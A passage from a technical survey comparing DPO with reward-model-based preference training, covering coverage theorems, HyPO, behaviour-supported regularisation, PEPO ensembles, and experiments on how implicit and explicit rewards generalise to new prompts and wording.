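$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}}\big),\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=O\big(C_{2R'/\beta}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{reward}}}\big).$$

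Here $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{reward}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses. The counterexample shows that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage, while the two-stage method needs only local coverage.

The separation is sharp when the reference policy gives some responses zero probability. Otherwise the two constants can be similar in size. Let $q$ be the lowest probability that the reference policy gives any response, so that $C_{\mathrm{glo}}=1/q$. A policy that gives this response with probability $p$, and otherwise follows the reference, has a KL of at most $p\log(1/q)$. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the local condition covers policies with a KL of up to 20. If $q=e^{-50}$, then $p$ can be 0.4, so the local constant is at least 40% of the global one.

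In the two-stage method, the closed form limits the ratio $\hat\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to $e^{2R'/\beta}$ at every response. If the true reward has the same bound $R'$, this limit can replace the local constant in the theorem. In the example it is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, compared with $e^{50}$ for global coverage. The two-stage method therefore has a much stronger guarantee, but neither bound is small enough for predicting how well a real policy will do.

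Neither theorem covers prompts missing from the preference data, because the comparisons, the policy training and the evaluation all use the same prompt distribution $\rho$. A guarantee for new prompts would need another condition on states, such as the density-ratio bound.

The KL bound goes slightly further, because it holds separately at each state where the policy stage reaches its optimum. If RMB-PO+'s list includes Portuguese prompts, its policy on those prompts stays within $2R'/\beta$ of the reference, however wrong the reward model is about Portuguese. The bound limits how much the policy changes but does not guarantee that it improves.

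### When shared features find the missing response

Leaving the recorded responses can also be the right thing to do. In another example from Song and colleagues, three responses have the features

$$\phi(y_1)=(1,0),\qquad\phi(y_2)=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12),\qquad\phi(y_3)=(0,1).$$

The policy is a softmax over these features, the reference policy is uniform, and people compare only $y_1$ and $y_2$. Let the true reward be $(1,10)\cdot\phi$, which gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights as $(10,1)$, which would make the covered response $y_1$ the best and defeat the purpose of the example.)

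With enough comparisons, DPO learns that $y_2$ is better than $y_1$ by 4.5. The best response, $y_3$, appears in none of the comparisons. Going from $y_2$ to $y_3$ changes the features in the same direction and by the same amount as going from $y_1$ to $y_2$, so the implicit reward of $y_3$ is another 4.5 higher. At $\beta=1$, the probability of $y_3$ rises from 33% to 98.9%, while $y_2$ falls to 1.1% and $y_1$ to 0.01%.

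This could explain why the preferred and the rejected responses often both become less likely during DPO training. Song and colleagues reproduced the pattern with 100 responses and 16 random features. They drew 10,000 comparisons from the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Under both DPO and the two-stage method, the preferred responses became less likely on average and the best response became more likely.

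If $y_3$ were a terrible response whose reward did not follow the features, the comparisons would be the same, and either method would still choose it almost every time. Song and colleagues also point out a milder failure. If the data contain a response with almost the same features as the best one, a small learning error can favour the recorded response, though the resulting policy is still nearly optimal.

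Another experiment used DPO without shared features on 500 responses, half of which appeared in comparisons. The average probability of the other half rose during training, and the cause is unclear. When each response has its own softmax score, a plain gradient step raises the preferred response's score by exactly as much as it lowers the rejected one's. If all scores start equal, the sum of their exponentials therefore cannot fall below its starting value, so an uncovered response cannot become more likely than it was at the start. The rise must come from something else in the set-up, such as the optimiser or an unequal start.

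### Adding the missing penalty to DPO

Song and colleagues' remedy, *hybrid preference optimisation* (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss and adds a reverse KL penalty on the policy's own responses:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_i)\big).$$

At each step, the algorithm computes the DPO loss on a batch of comparisons. It then samples two new responses per prompt and lowers the probability of the one with the higher log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. No person or reward model judges the new responses. In the three-response example, the penalty on sampled responses rules out the policy that moves probability to $y_3$, because the loss now penalises every sample of $y_3$.

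Song and colleagues tested HyPO on the TL;DR dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge on 600 posts. The figures are means over three runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The fall in KL is large compared with the variation between runs, which was at most about 4. HyPO's win rate is still below PPO's. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better, a possibility their theory does not cover.

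The gains are smaller on general chat. Training updated the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09. HyPO also had an extra penalty on response length in this experiment, so it is harder to attribute its advantage over DPO to the KL term alone. HyPO took 18 hours to train, compared with 3 for DPO.

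HyPO samples responses only to prompts in the preference data. If each token is treated as a separate step, HyPO also trains on unlabelled states, which are the partial responses the policy generates from these prompts. The KL term does not require preference comparisons, so a developer could also apply it to unlabelled prompts. This would keep the policy close to the reference on those prompts but add no information about which responses people prefer.

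### Reward models fail on unfamiliar responses too

The guarantee for the two-stage method depends on an average error over the reference policy's responses, and this average can be small even when the error on a rare response is large. Suppose the reference policy gives a useless response one time in a thousand. The reward model scores this response at 1, but its true reward is 0. Every other response has a true reward of 0.5, which the model scores correctly. The mean squared error is 0.001, but with $\beta=0.05$ the optimal policy under the learned reward gives the useless response 96% of the time, and the expected true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.02.

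This is over-optimisation. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how it relates to unfamiliar text. They trained a model to predict the next token in the reward model's training data and called its distribution the *behaviour policy*, written here as $\mu$. A token is *supported* in a state if $\mu$ gives it a positive probability, and a response is supported if all of its tokens are. They collected responses during RLHF training, paired each with the starting model's response to the same prompt, and checked whether the reward model picked the better one, as judged by a larger *gold* model used in place of human judgement.

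The reward model was right on 75.9% of the pairs with supported responses, about the same as on its test set, and on 58.1% of the pairs with unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%. Unsupported responses became more common later in training, when the policy had also been optimised for longer against the reward model. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from the policy exploiting the reward model's mistakes, and not from the responses being unfamiliar.

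A separate reward model does not by itself solve the problem of responses missing from the preference data. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, but that distance is a poor guide to where the reward model is accurate.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

A method is *pessimistic* if it subtracts uncertainty from the estimated reward, as Xiong and colleagues' method does. The uncertainty is large for a response that the preference data do not cover, so the method rejects that response even if its estimated reward is high. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) attributes the same approach to Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), who study offline preference-based reinforcement learning.

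Song and colleagues credit Zhan and colleagues with a guarantee that requires only *single-policy coverage*, which means the data must cover the responses of the policy to be matched but can omit all others. For example, if the best policy chooses equally between two responses and the data consist of those two in equal shares, coverage is perfect. Song and colleagues conjecture that a KL penalty alone cannot achieve this guarantee, because a policy with a modest KL can still make a rare response many times more likely. But they describe Zhan and colleagues' algorithm as computationally intractable, so it cannot be used for language models.

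A pessimistic method's caution depends on how it measures uncertainty. If every response has a separate reward, $y_3$ in the three-feature example is completely uncertain, so the method avoids it. Under the linear measure of Xiong and colleagues, the pair $y_2$ and $y_3$ has the same feature difference as the recorded pair, so enough comparisons of the recorded pair make the uncertainty for both pairs small. The method would then choose $y_3$, as DPO does.

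### Penalising unsupported tokens

The method of Dai and colleagues, *behaviour-supported policy optimisation*, intervenes at the level of tokens. PPO uses an estimate of future reward to decide which tokens to make more likely. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the estimated future reward after token $a$ in state $s$, with $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ a discount factor. The method changes the target for this estimate to

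$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\begin{cases}\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}[Q(s',a')]&\text{if }\mu(a\mid s)>0,\\[2pt]Q_{\min}&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible total reward. A response that contains an unsupported token therefore counts as the worst possible from that token on, whatever the reward model would score it. A response that appears nowhere in the data can still pass if each of its tokens is a plausible continuation.

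Dai and colleagues prove that these updates converge, that the resulting policy uses only supported tokens, and that it improves at every step until it is the best such policy, as measured by the learned reward. That reward was wrong on about a quarter of the supported pairs, and the proof assumes exact optimisation. A network's softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so anyone applying the definition of a supported token has to choose a cut-off.

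For the tests, they trained a gold model on 57,000 UltraFeedback pairs and used it to relabel 30,000 examples. They then trained reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on the relabelled examples. The policy started from Alpaca-7B. Under most of the five comparison methods, which included a KL penalty and two kinds of reward-model ensemble, the learned reward kept rising while the gold reward stalled or fell. Under the new method both rose, and the gold reward ended highest at all three sizes. The number of unsupported tokens per response stayed low under the new method but climbed steeply in the runs that over-optimised. The policy could also move further from the reference than was safe with a KL penalty.

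The method rejects good responses as well as bad ones if their tokens are unsupported. Dai and colleagues say that unfamiliar prompts need further study, because the reward model may not be reliable on any response to such a prompt. If every token is unsupported in some state, all of them get the same value $Q_{\min}$, so the values give no basis for choosing between them. In practice $\mu$ is a neural network that produces a prediction for any prompt, so the result depends on how well its predictions generalise to unfamiliar prompts.

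### An ensemble of DPO policies

Barla and colleagues bring pessimism to DPO without a reward model. Their method, PEPO, divides the comparisons into $L$ equal parts and trains a separate DPO policy $\tilde\pi^\ell$ on each, with a modified loss that gives smaller margins where the evidence is thin. The final policy gives a response a probability proportional to the lowest value that any member assigns it:

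$$\pi_{\mathrm{out}}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \min_{\ell}\ \tilde\pi^\ell(a\mid s)\,e^{-\zeta^\ell(s)}.$$

The term $\zeta^\ell(s)$ puts the members' implicit rewards on a common scale. If we ignore this term, an uncovered response to which three members assign 60%, 30% and 1% enters the formula with the minimum, 1%. If all three assign it 60%, taking the minimum offers no protection. Dai and colleagues raise this objection to ensembles of reward models, whose members may all make the same mistake on unfamiliar text. The objection applies here too, because the members start from the same pretrained network.

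Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee for the *tabular* case, where the method learns about every prompt and response separately. With $n$ comparisons, the shortfall against any policy $\pi^\star$ is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^\star e^{R_{\max}}\,|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal A|^2\log(1/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C^\star=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\sum_a\frac{\pi^\star(a\mid s)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(a\mid s)},$$

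with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to logarithmic factors and powers of $R_{\max}$. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the unknown distribution of the recorded responses, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of prompts and responses. The coefficient $C^\star$ expresses single-policy coverage, so responses that $\pi^\star$ never gives can be missing from the data. Earlier DPO variants with comparable guarantees need to know $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ or a policy that it covers well.

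With 1,000 prompts and 100 possible responses to each, $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|^2$ is already 10 million, so the bound is informative only with well over 10 million comparisons. The bound again uses a single prompt distribution. Barla and colleagues call it an open question whether the guarantee extends to models with shared parameters.

Their experiments do use such models, trained on UltraFeedback. For each, DPO's win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose for a few epochs and then dropped considerably, while PEPO's rose and levelled off once $L$ was 2 or 3. They also compared PEPO with two other pessimistic variants: $\chi^2$PO, which adds a penalty based on the $\chi^2$ divergence, and regularised preference optimisation, the DPO variant with an added term for the preferred responses.

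| Model | PEPO | $\chi^2$PO | DPO with the added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Each figure comes from the method's best epoch and has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.6 points. The two competing methods lack their usual guarantees here because the recorded responses came from a mixture of other models, including GPT-4. On the two 7B models, a larger $L$ made PEPO worse because each member then had fewer comparisons to learn from.

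Sampling exactly from the combined policy takes repeated attempts. One member proposes a response, and the algorithm accepts it with a probability that depends on how much the others agree. When the members disagree strongly on a prompt, most attempts fail. Barla and colleagues suggest that the system could then answer that it does not know, which might be useful on prompts unlike any in the data, but they have not tested this. For their larger experiments, they used a faster approximation that combines the members token by token and has a somewhat lower win rate.

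## How well explicit and implicit rewards carry over to new prompts

To compare the two kinds of reward directly, researchers start from one language model and train an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on the same preference data. They then count how often each ranks a new pair of responses as the annotators did. In the break-even example, this accuracy helped to decide whether training at an unlabelled state was worthwhile. Two papers report such comparisons, and their results for unfamiliar prompts appear to conflict.

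### Training on one dataset and testing on five others

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* tests instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. The researchers trained each model on one of three datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH), UltraFeedback, or conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. They then measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five others: the other two training sets, a summarisation set, the general instruction set Nectar, and WebGPT, which contains long answers to questions from a Reddit forum.

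With three random seeds, there were 27 runs. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of runs on held-out pairs from the training dataset, and in over 90% on the other five datasets. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three language models.

| Training data | Same dataset: explicit | Same dataset: implicit | Other datasets: explicit | Other datasets: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
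| Arena | 77.7 | 79.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
| HH | 71.6 | 72.3 | 66.8 | 63.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 80.5 | 78.8 | 67.9 | 65.4 |

Out of distribution, the implicit reward was about 3 points less accurate than the explicit model on average, and 7 points less accurate at worst. The change of dataset lowered accuracy by more than this gap, by about 10 points for the explicit model and about 13 for the implicit reward. Some of this drop may come from noisier labels in the test sets, but label noise affects both rewards alike.

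Despite the averages, the implicit reward was ahead with Gemma-2B in 4 of the 15 pairings of a training set with a different test set. After training on Arena, for instance, it scored 68.8% on Nectar, compared with 67.8% for the explicit model. Both datasets are largely chat. The explicit model's largest lead, about 5 points, came from training on HH and testing on Nectar.

### Changing the prompts or the responses

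*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* includes two narrower tests on Gemma-2B to separate the effects of new prompts from those of new responses.

The explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit one under both a prompt shift and a response shift. In the prompt-shift test, the models trained on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then ranked summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The same group of annotators labelled both datasets, which makes a change in standards less likely. In the response-shift test, the models trained on UltraFeedback and were tested on new responses to prompts from the same dataset. Two versions of Llama-3-8B wrote these responses, and GPT-4 labelled them.

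The news test comes closest to the case of unlabelled prompts, but it does not fully isolate the effect of new prompts. A summary takes much of its vocabulary from its source, so summaries of news articles also use different words from summaries of Reddit posts. Poor results could therefore come from unfamiliar wording in the summaries rather than from unfamiliar prompts.

A further experiment used the rewards for training. The researchers first trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then continued on different prompts without human labels. The policy generated eight responses to each prompt, a reward scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a new comparison for DPO. The researchers ran this procedure once with the explicit model as the scorer and once with the DPO policy's implicit reward. The figures are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval,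 in per cent.

| Scorer | Before DPO | After DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| explicit reward model | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| implicit reward | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

Both scorers improved the policy on these prompts, the explicit model by 3.8 points and the implicit reward by 1.0. Nearly all of the gain came in the first round. The comparison holds the prompts and the training method fixed, so the gap comes from the scorer. However, both the prompts and the responses were new to the scorer, and the experiment covers only a 2-billion-parameter model.

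### How one update changes the reward of an unseen pair

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to how each reward uses the words of a response. Let $h(s,a)$ be the network's final hidden vector after it has processed prompt $s$ and response $a$. An explicit reward model computes $\hat r(s,a)=u^\top h(s,a)$ with a learned vector $u$. Suppose that training changes $u$ but leaves the hidden vectors fixed. One gradient step of size $\eta$ on the comparison $(s,a,a')$, whose current margin is $m$, changes the reward of an unseen pair $(\tilde s,\tilde a)$ by

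$$\eta\,\sigma(-m)\;h(\tilde s,\tilde a)^\top\big[h(s,a)-h(s,a')\big].$$

The reward for a new pair rises if its hidden vector is closer in direction to the vector of the preferred response than to that of the rejected one. The words affect the reward only through the hidden vectors. If pretraining gives a paraphrase nearly the same vector as the original response, the two rewards change together even if the responses share no words.

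The implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Write $a_l$ for the $l$th token of a response and $a_{<l}$ for the tokens before it. If training changes only the last layer, which turns hidden vectors into token probabilities, a small step changes the implicit reward of the unseen pair by approximately

$$\begin{aligned}\eta\beta^2\sigma(-m)\Big[&\sum_{k,l}\rho_{kl}(a)\,h(\tilde s,\tilde a_{<k})^\top h(s,a_{<l})\\&-\sum_{k,l}\rho_{kl}(a')\,h(\tilde s,\tilde a_{<k})^\top h(s,a'_{<l})\Big].\end{aligned}$$

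The hidden vectors still appear, but each overlap now has a coefficient that depends on the tokens:

$$\begin{aligned}\rho_{kl}(a)=\;&\mathbf 1[\tilde a_k=a_l]-\pi(\tilde a_k\mid s,a_{<l})-\pi(a_l\mid\tilde s,\tilde a_{<k})\\&+\sum_v\pi(v\mid\tilde s,\tilde a_{<k})\,\pi(v\mid s,a_{<l}).\end{aligned}$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose the policy gives "yes" and "certainly" a probability of one half each at some point in both responses, and the preferred training response has "yes" there. If the new response also has "yes", the coefficient is $1-0.5-0.5+0.5=0.5$, so the update raises that response's reward when the hidden vectors are aligned. If the new response has "certainly", the coefficient is $-0.5$, and the same update lowers its reward.

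Synonyms compete because the probabilities at each position must sum to 1. When an update makes "yes" more likely, it has to take probability from other words, much of it from words that were likely in the same place. Similarly, an update that makes "no" less likely in a rejected response can make "nope" more likely. An implicit reward can therefore fit the comparisons well and still rank paraphrases in the wrong order.

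### A theorem about unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues prove a sharp form of this result in Theorem 2. They keep the hidden vectors fixed and assume that every training response is a single token and that an explicit model and an implicit reward can each rank the whole training set correctly. Training uses gradient descent with a sufficiently small step size, and the test responses are single tokens that never appear as training responses.

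Under these conditions, both rewards eventually fit the training set perfectly. On the test pairs, the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 50% throughout training, whatever the hidden vectors are. The explicit model's accuracy depends on those vectors, and after enough training it correctly ranks at least the pairs that the *max-margin separator* ranks correctly. This separator is the direction in the space of hidden vectors that separates preferred from rejected training responses by the widest gap.

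The proof for the implicit reward relies on the last layer having one row of parameters for each token. The normalising constant cancels in the margin between two single-token responses, so the DPO loss involves only the rows of the two compared tokens. The row of a token outside the training data gets no gradient and never changes. Two such tokens therefore keep an implicit margin of zero at every prompt, which is a tie and counts as half correct.

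The same reasoning explains the more favourable result of Im and Li, whose guarantee covers new prompts with familiar responses. Theorem 2 applies even at a familiar prompt if the responses are new. So an implicit reward that fails on a new prompt may be failing because the response is also new.

The theorem does not predict 50% accuracy in practice, because long responses rarely consist entirely of unseen tokens and ordinary training also changes the hidden vectors. It also doesn't guarantee that explicit models do well, since the max-margin separator can rank unseen pairs wrongly if the hidden vectors of good and bad responses are poorly arranged.

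### The paraphrase test

To test the prediction, Razin and colleagues took statements from Anthropic's persona dataset and asked whether the model agreed with them. They wrote four preferred responses that express agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones that express disagreement, such as "My judgement: never". They trained all the weights of four language models, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 80 prompts. They then tested the models on the training prompts and 40 new ones, using both the original responses and paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

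| Responses | Prompts | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | training | 1 | 1 |
| original | new | 1 | 1 |
| paraphrased | training | 1 | 0.022 |
| paraphrased | new | 1 | 0.019 |

New prompts made no difference to either reward. New wording did not change the explicit model's accuracy, but it made the implicit reward wrong about 98% of the time, as expected from the competition between synonyms. Other learning rates and values of $\beta$ gave similar results.

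The choice of words may exaggerate the effect. All the preferred paraphrases begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected originals but none of the preferred originals. Training therefore makes "My" a less likely opening, which lowers the implicit reward of every preferred paraphrase. The implicit reward still depends on particular tokens, but paraphrases with other openings might have given an accuracy closer to 50%.

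The result matters for unlabelled prompts because nobody has written responses for them. If a method scores the policy's own samples, as RMB-PO+ does, the reward is always applied to new wording, and the same would be true of an implicit reward used as the scorer.

### Chat and maths on six models

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One setting used 2,000 UltraFeedback comparisons for training, and the other used 1,000 from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses and translated them into French and Spanish, but the prompts were unchanged. The researchers checked 40 paraphrases by hand and found that 39 kept the original meaning. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over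 the six models and three seeds.

| Training data | Test data | Kind of shift | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | none | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | paraphrased responses | wording | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback | French responses | wording | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Spanish responses | wording | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench maths | domain | 51.3 | 73.7 |
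| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | domain | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | domain | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | none | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench maths | wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback, all four versions | domain | 48.1 | 46.1 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | domain | 60.4 | 74.0 |

The explicit model was more accurate on average in every test of new wording, as the theory predicts. After training on UltraFeedback, it was also about 11 points ahead without any shift. Razin and colleagues explain this lead by noting that a held-out response is usually similar in meaning to some training responses but worded differently.

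In the chat setting, each reward lost about 7 points under paraphrasing. Under translation into French, the explicit model lost 11 points and the implicit reward only 3, but the explicit model stayed ahead because it had started with a larger lead. The maths setting gives much stronger evidence that new wording harms the implicit reward more. On RewardBench maths, which covers the same subject as the training data, the implicit reward's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, while the explicit model's stayed close to 100%.

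When the domain changed, the implicit reward did about as well as the explicit model or better. After chat training, its accuracy averaged 72.0% over the three tests, compared with 62.1% for the explicit model. The advantage varied even between maths tests, from none on RewardMATH to 22 points on RewardBench maths, so the change of subject cannot be the whole cause. After maths training, the two rewards had similar accuracies on the UltraFeedback pairs, but neither was useful there because both did slightly worse than guessing.

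Code was the only domain where the implicit reward was consistently more accurate than the explicit one. It led in 13 of 18 runs after chat training and in 16 of 18 after maths training. Its sensitivity to tokens may help, since a correct program can differ from a faulty one by a single token, but Razin and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

They also tested two other explanations for the gap, using Llama-3.1-8B. An explicit model uses the hidden vector of the finished response, whereas the implicit reward also depends on the vectors of unfinished text, which could be misleading. The pattern stayed the same when they gave the explicit model the average of all the vectors in the response, and when they removed the reference policy from the implicit reward. They also tried a third kind of reward, the probability that a model answers "Yes" when asked whether a response is correct. It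 too was more robust to new wording than the implicit reward.

### Why the two papers disagree

In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, which covers work up to September 2025, Xiao, Wang and colleagues rate out-of-distribution generalisation as "strong" for RLHF and "weak" for DPO. They base the DPO rating on the earlier experiments with Gemma and Mistral, and cite Li and colleagues' error analysis for RLHF. That analysis concerns the states a policy trains on and does not measure how accurate reward models are on new prompts. The ratings also need qualifying in light of the results on maths and code.

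The papers disagree partly because they define a shift differently. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* counts a different preference dataset as out of distribution, but most of its datasets contain general questions and instructions, and Nectar takes some of its prompts from UltraFeedback. In the terms of Razin and colleagues, moving between such datasets may mostly change the wording, which favours the explicit model in both papers. The move from Reddit summaries to news summaries could also count as a change of wording, since the task stays the same, but it could equally count as a change of domain.

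This explanation does not cover every result. In the earlier experiments, both rewards were also tested on RewardBench's reasoning category, which consists of maths and code. After training on UltraFeedback, an explicit Gemma-2B model scored 83.0% and the implicit reward 71.7%. Razin and colleagues trained on the same dataset but found that the implicit reward did better on maths and code.

The choice of language model alone seems unlikely to explain this reversal. The six models Razin and colleagues used included a newer Gemma model of similar size, and the implicit reward did better than the explicit reward on RewardBench maths in 14 of their 18 runs.

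The two papers also tuned the rewards differently. In the earlier experiments, the researchers chose each reward's settings by its accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. They trained the explicit model for one pass with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, and the DPO model for two passes with $10^{-6}$ and $\beta=0.03$. Razin and colleagues used five passes and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for both rewards, with $\beta=0.01$ for the implicit one. They repeated the chat experiment on Llama-3.1-8B with higher and lower learning rates and values of $\beta$, and the pattern did not change. In the earlier search on Gemma-7B, varying the settings changed held-out accuracy by only one or two points. Tuning could matter more on unfamiliar data, but it does not look like the main cause.

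The amount of training data differs much more. Razin and colleagues used 2,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, while the earlier experiments used at least 100,000. The table lists maths and code results from the two papers in order of training set size. The first row is the simple average of the maths and code results for Razin and colleagues' six models. The other rows are RewardBench reasoning scores for Gemma-2B.

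| Training data | Comparisons | Explicit | Implicit | Explicit minus implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback sample | 2,000 | 63.4 | 78.4 | −15.0 |
| Arena | 22,000 | 62.0 | 73.6 | −11.6 |
| HH | 115,000 | 70.3 | 65.0 | +5.4 |
| UltraFeedback | at least 100,000 | 83.0 | 71.7 | +11.2 |

The implicit reward is ahead with the two smaller training sets, and the explicit model is ahead with the two larger ones. Between the two UltraFeedback rows, the explicit model gains about 20 points, while the implicit reward loses about 7. An explicit model may therefore need many comparisons before its scores are reliable in a distant domain. That would reconcile the two papers, but four rows are little evidence, and the datasets differ in content as well as size. Training both rewards on 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 comparisons from one dataset would test this directly.

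Data size might also explain the difference on held-out pairs from the same dataset. After five passes over 2,000 comparisons, the rewards trained by Razin and colleagues ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly, yet the implicit reward ranked only 64.6% of the held-out pairs correctly. A larger dataset contains more of the tokens that appear in new responses, so the implicit reward's reliance on tokens should cause fewer errors. If so, the explicit model's 11-point lead on held-out pairs would shrink as the data grew. In the earlier experiments on UltraFeedback, the lead was only about 2 points.

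The category "new prompts" is therefore too broad to guide a developer who has unlabelled prompts. If the prompts resemble those in the preference data but the responses are worded differently, results in both papers favour an explicit reward model. An implicit reward may be more accurate, particularly on code, when the prompts come from a distant domain and there are few comparisons.

### Generating and judging

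Another hypothesis is that implicit rewards do worse because the same network has to both score and generate responses. Generating a good response is often harder than judging one, so if an implicit reward became accurate only once its policy could generate good responses, it would be less accurate than an explicit reward on tasks where generation is hard.

Razin and colleagues show that a policy's implicit reward can rank every correct response above every incorrect one even if the policy almost never generates a correct response. For any task with correct and incorrect responses, multiplying the reference policy's probability of each correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 gives a new policy. Its implicit reward scores every correct response exactly $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one, but it is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as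 the reference policy to generate a correct response. With $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, so if the reference policy succeeds once in a trillion attempts, the new policy succeeds at most about once in 45 million.

The bound is much weaker at a smaller $\beta$. With $\beta=0.01$, the value used in the paper's experiments, a margin of 1 gives a factor of $e^{100}$, which would allow the policy to generate correct responses every time. So the proof shows that a policy can judge responses well but generate poor ones, and showing that training produces this combination takes an experiment.

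The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but computer scientists believe that finding one is hard in general. Each prompt described a graph with 10 vertices and at least one Hamiltonian cycle. The preferred response was one of these cycles, and the rejected response was an ordering of the vertices that did not form one. Pythia-1B was trained on 1,000 graphs and tested on 200 more.

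The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, and the explicit model ranked 98.0% correctly. With one attempt per graph, the DPO policy failed to generate a cycle for any of the 1,200 graphs. This is good evidence against the claim that an implicit reward can rank responses accurately only if its policy can also generate good ones.

The task may suit an implicit reward unusually well. One can check a route step by step, by whether each vertex has an edge to the next, and an implicit reward is already a sum of terms for successive tokens. An essay's helpfulness is harder to judge in steps. The test graphs also came from the same random process as the training graphs, so the experiment provides little evidence about unfamiliar states.

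It also does not refute Swamy and colleagues' explanation for the success of two-stage methods, because their argument concerns the quality of the trained policy. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generation may still contribute to differences between policies, and suggest that DPO's reliance on tokens could be another cause.

### Evidence from larger models

The matched comparisons only cover models with up to 8 billion parameters. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models generalise across diverse preferences, adds newer models but not larger ones. On its pairs, the implicit reward of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO was 55.4% accurate, while four explicit reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 61.9% and 70.0%. On reasoning, the implicit reward scored 54.1%, while those explicit models scored between 61.2% and 65.9%.

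The result agrees with the earlier experiments but does not replicate them, because the models did not all train on the same comparisons or start from the same network. Differences in data alone could produce a gap of this size. The effect of scale on the comparison probably depends on the hidden vectors. If larger networks give paraphrases more similar vectors, explicit reward models should become more robust to new wording, while the implicit reward would still depend on which tokens the responses use.

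## Language models compared on prompts outside the preference data

A more accurate reward does not guarantee a better policy, so researchers also compare the responses that trained policies generate. They usually measure the win rate against a reference response, with another language model as the judge. Most tests of DPO and reward-model-based training in an unfamiliar domain have used news articles after training on Reddit posts, and their results conflict on which method does better.

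### From Reddit posts to news articles

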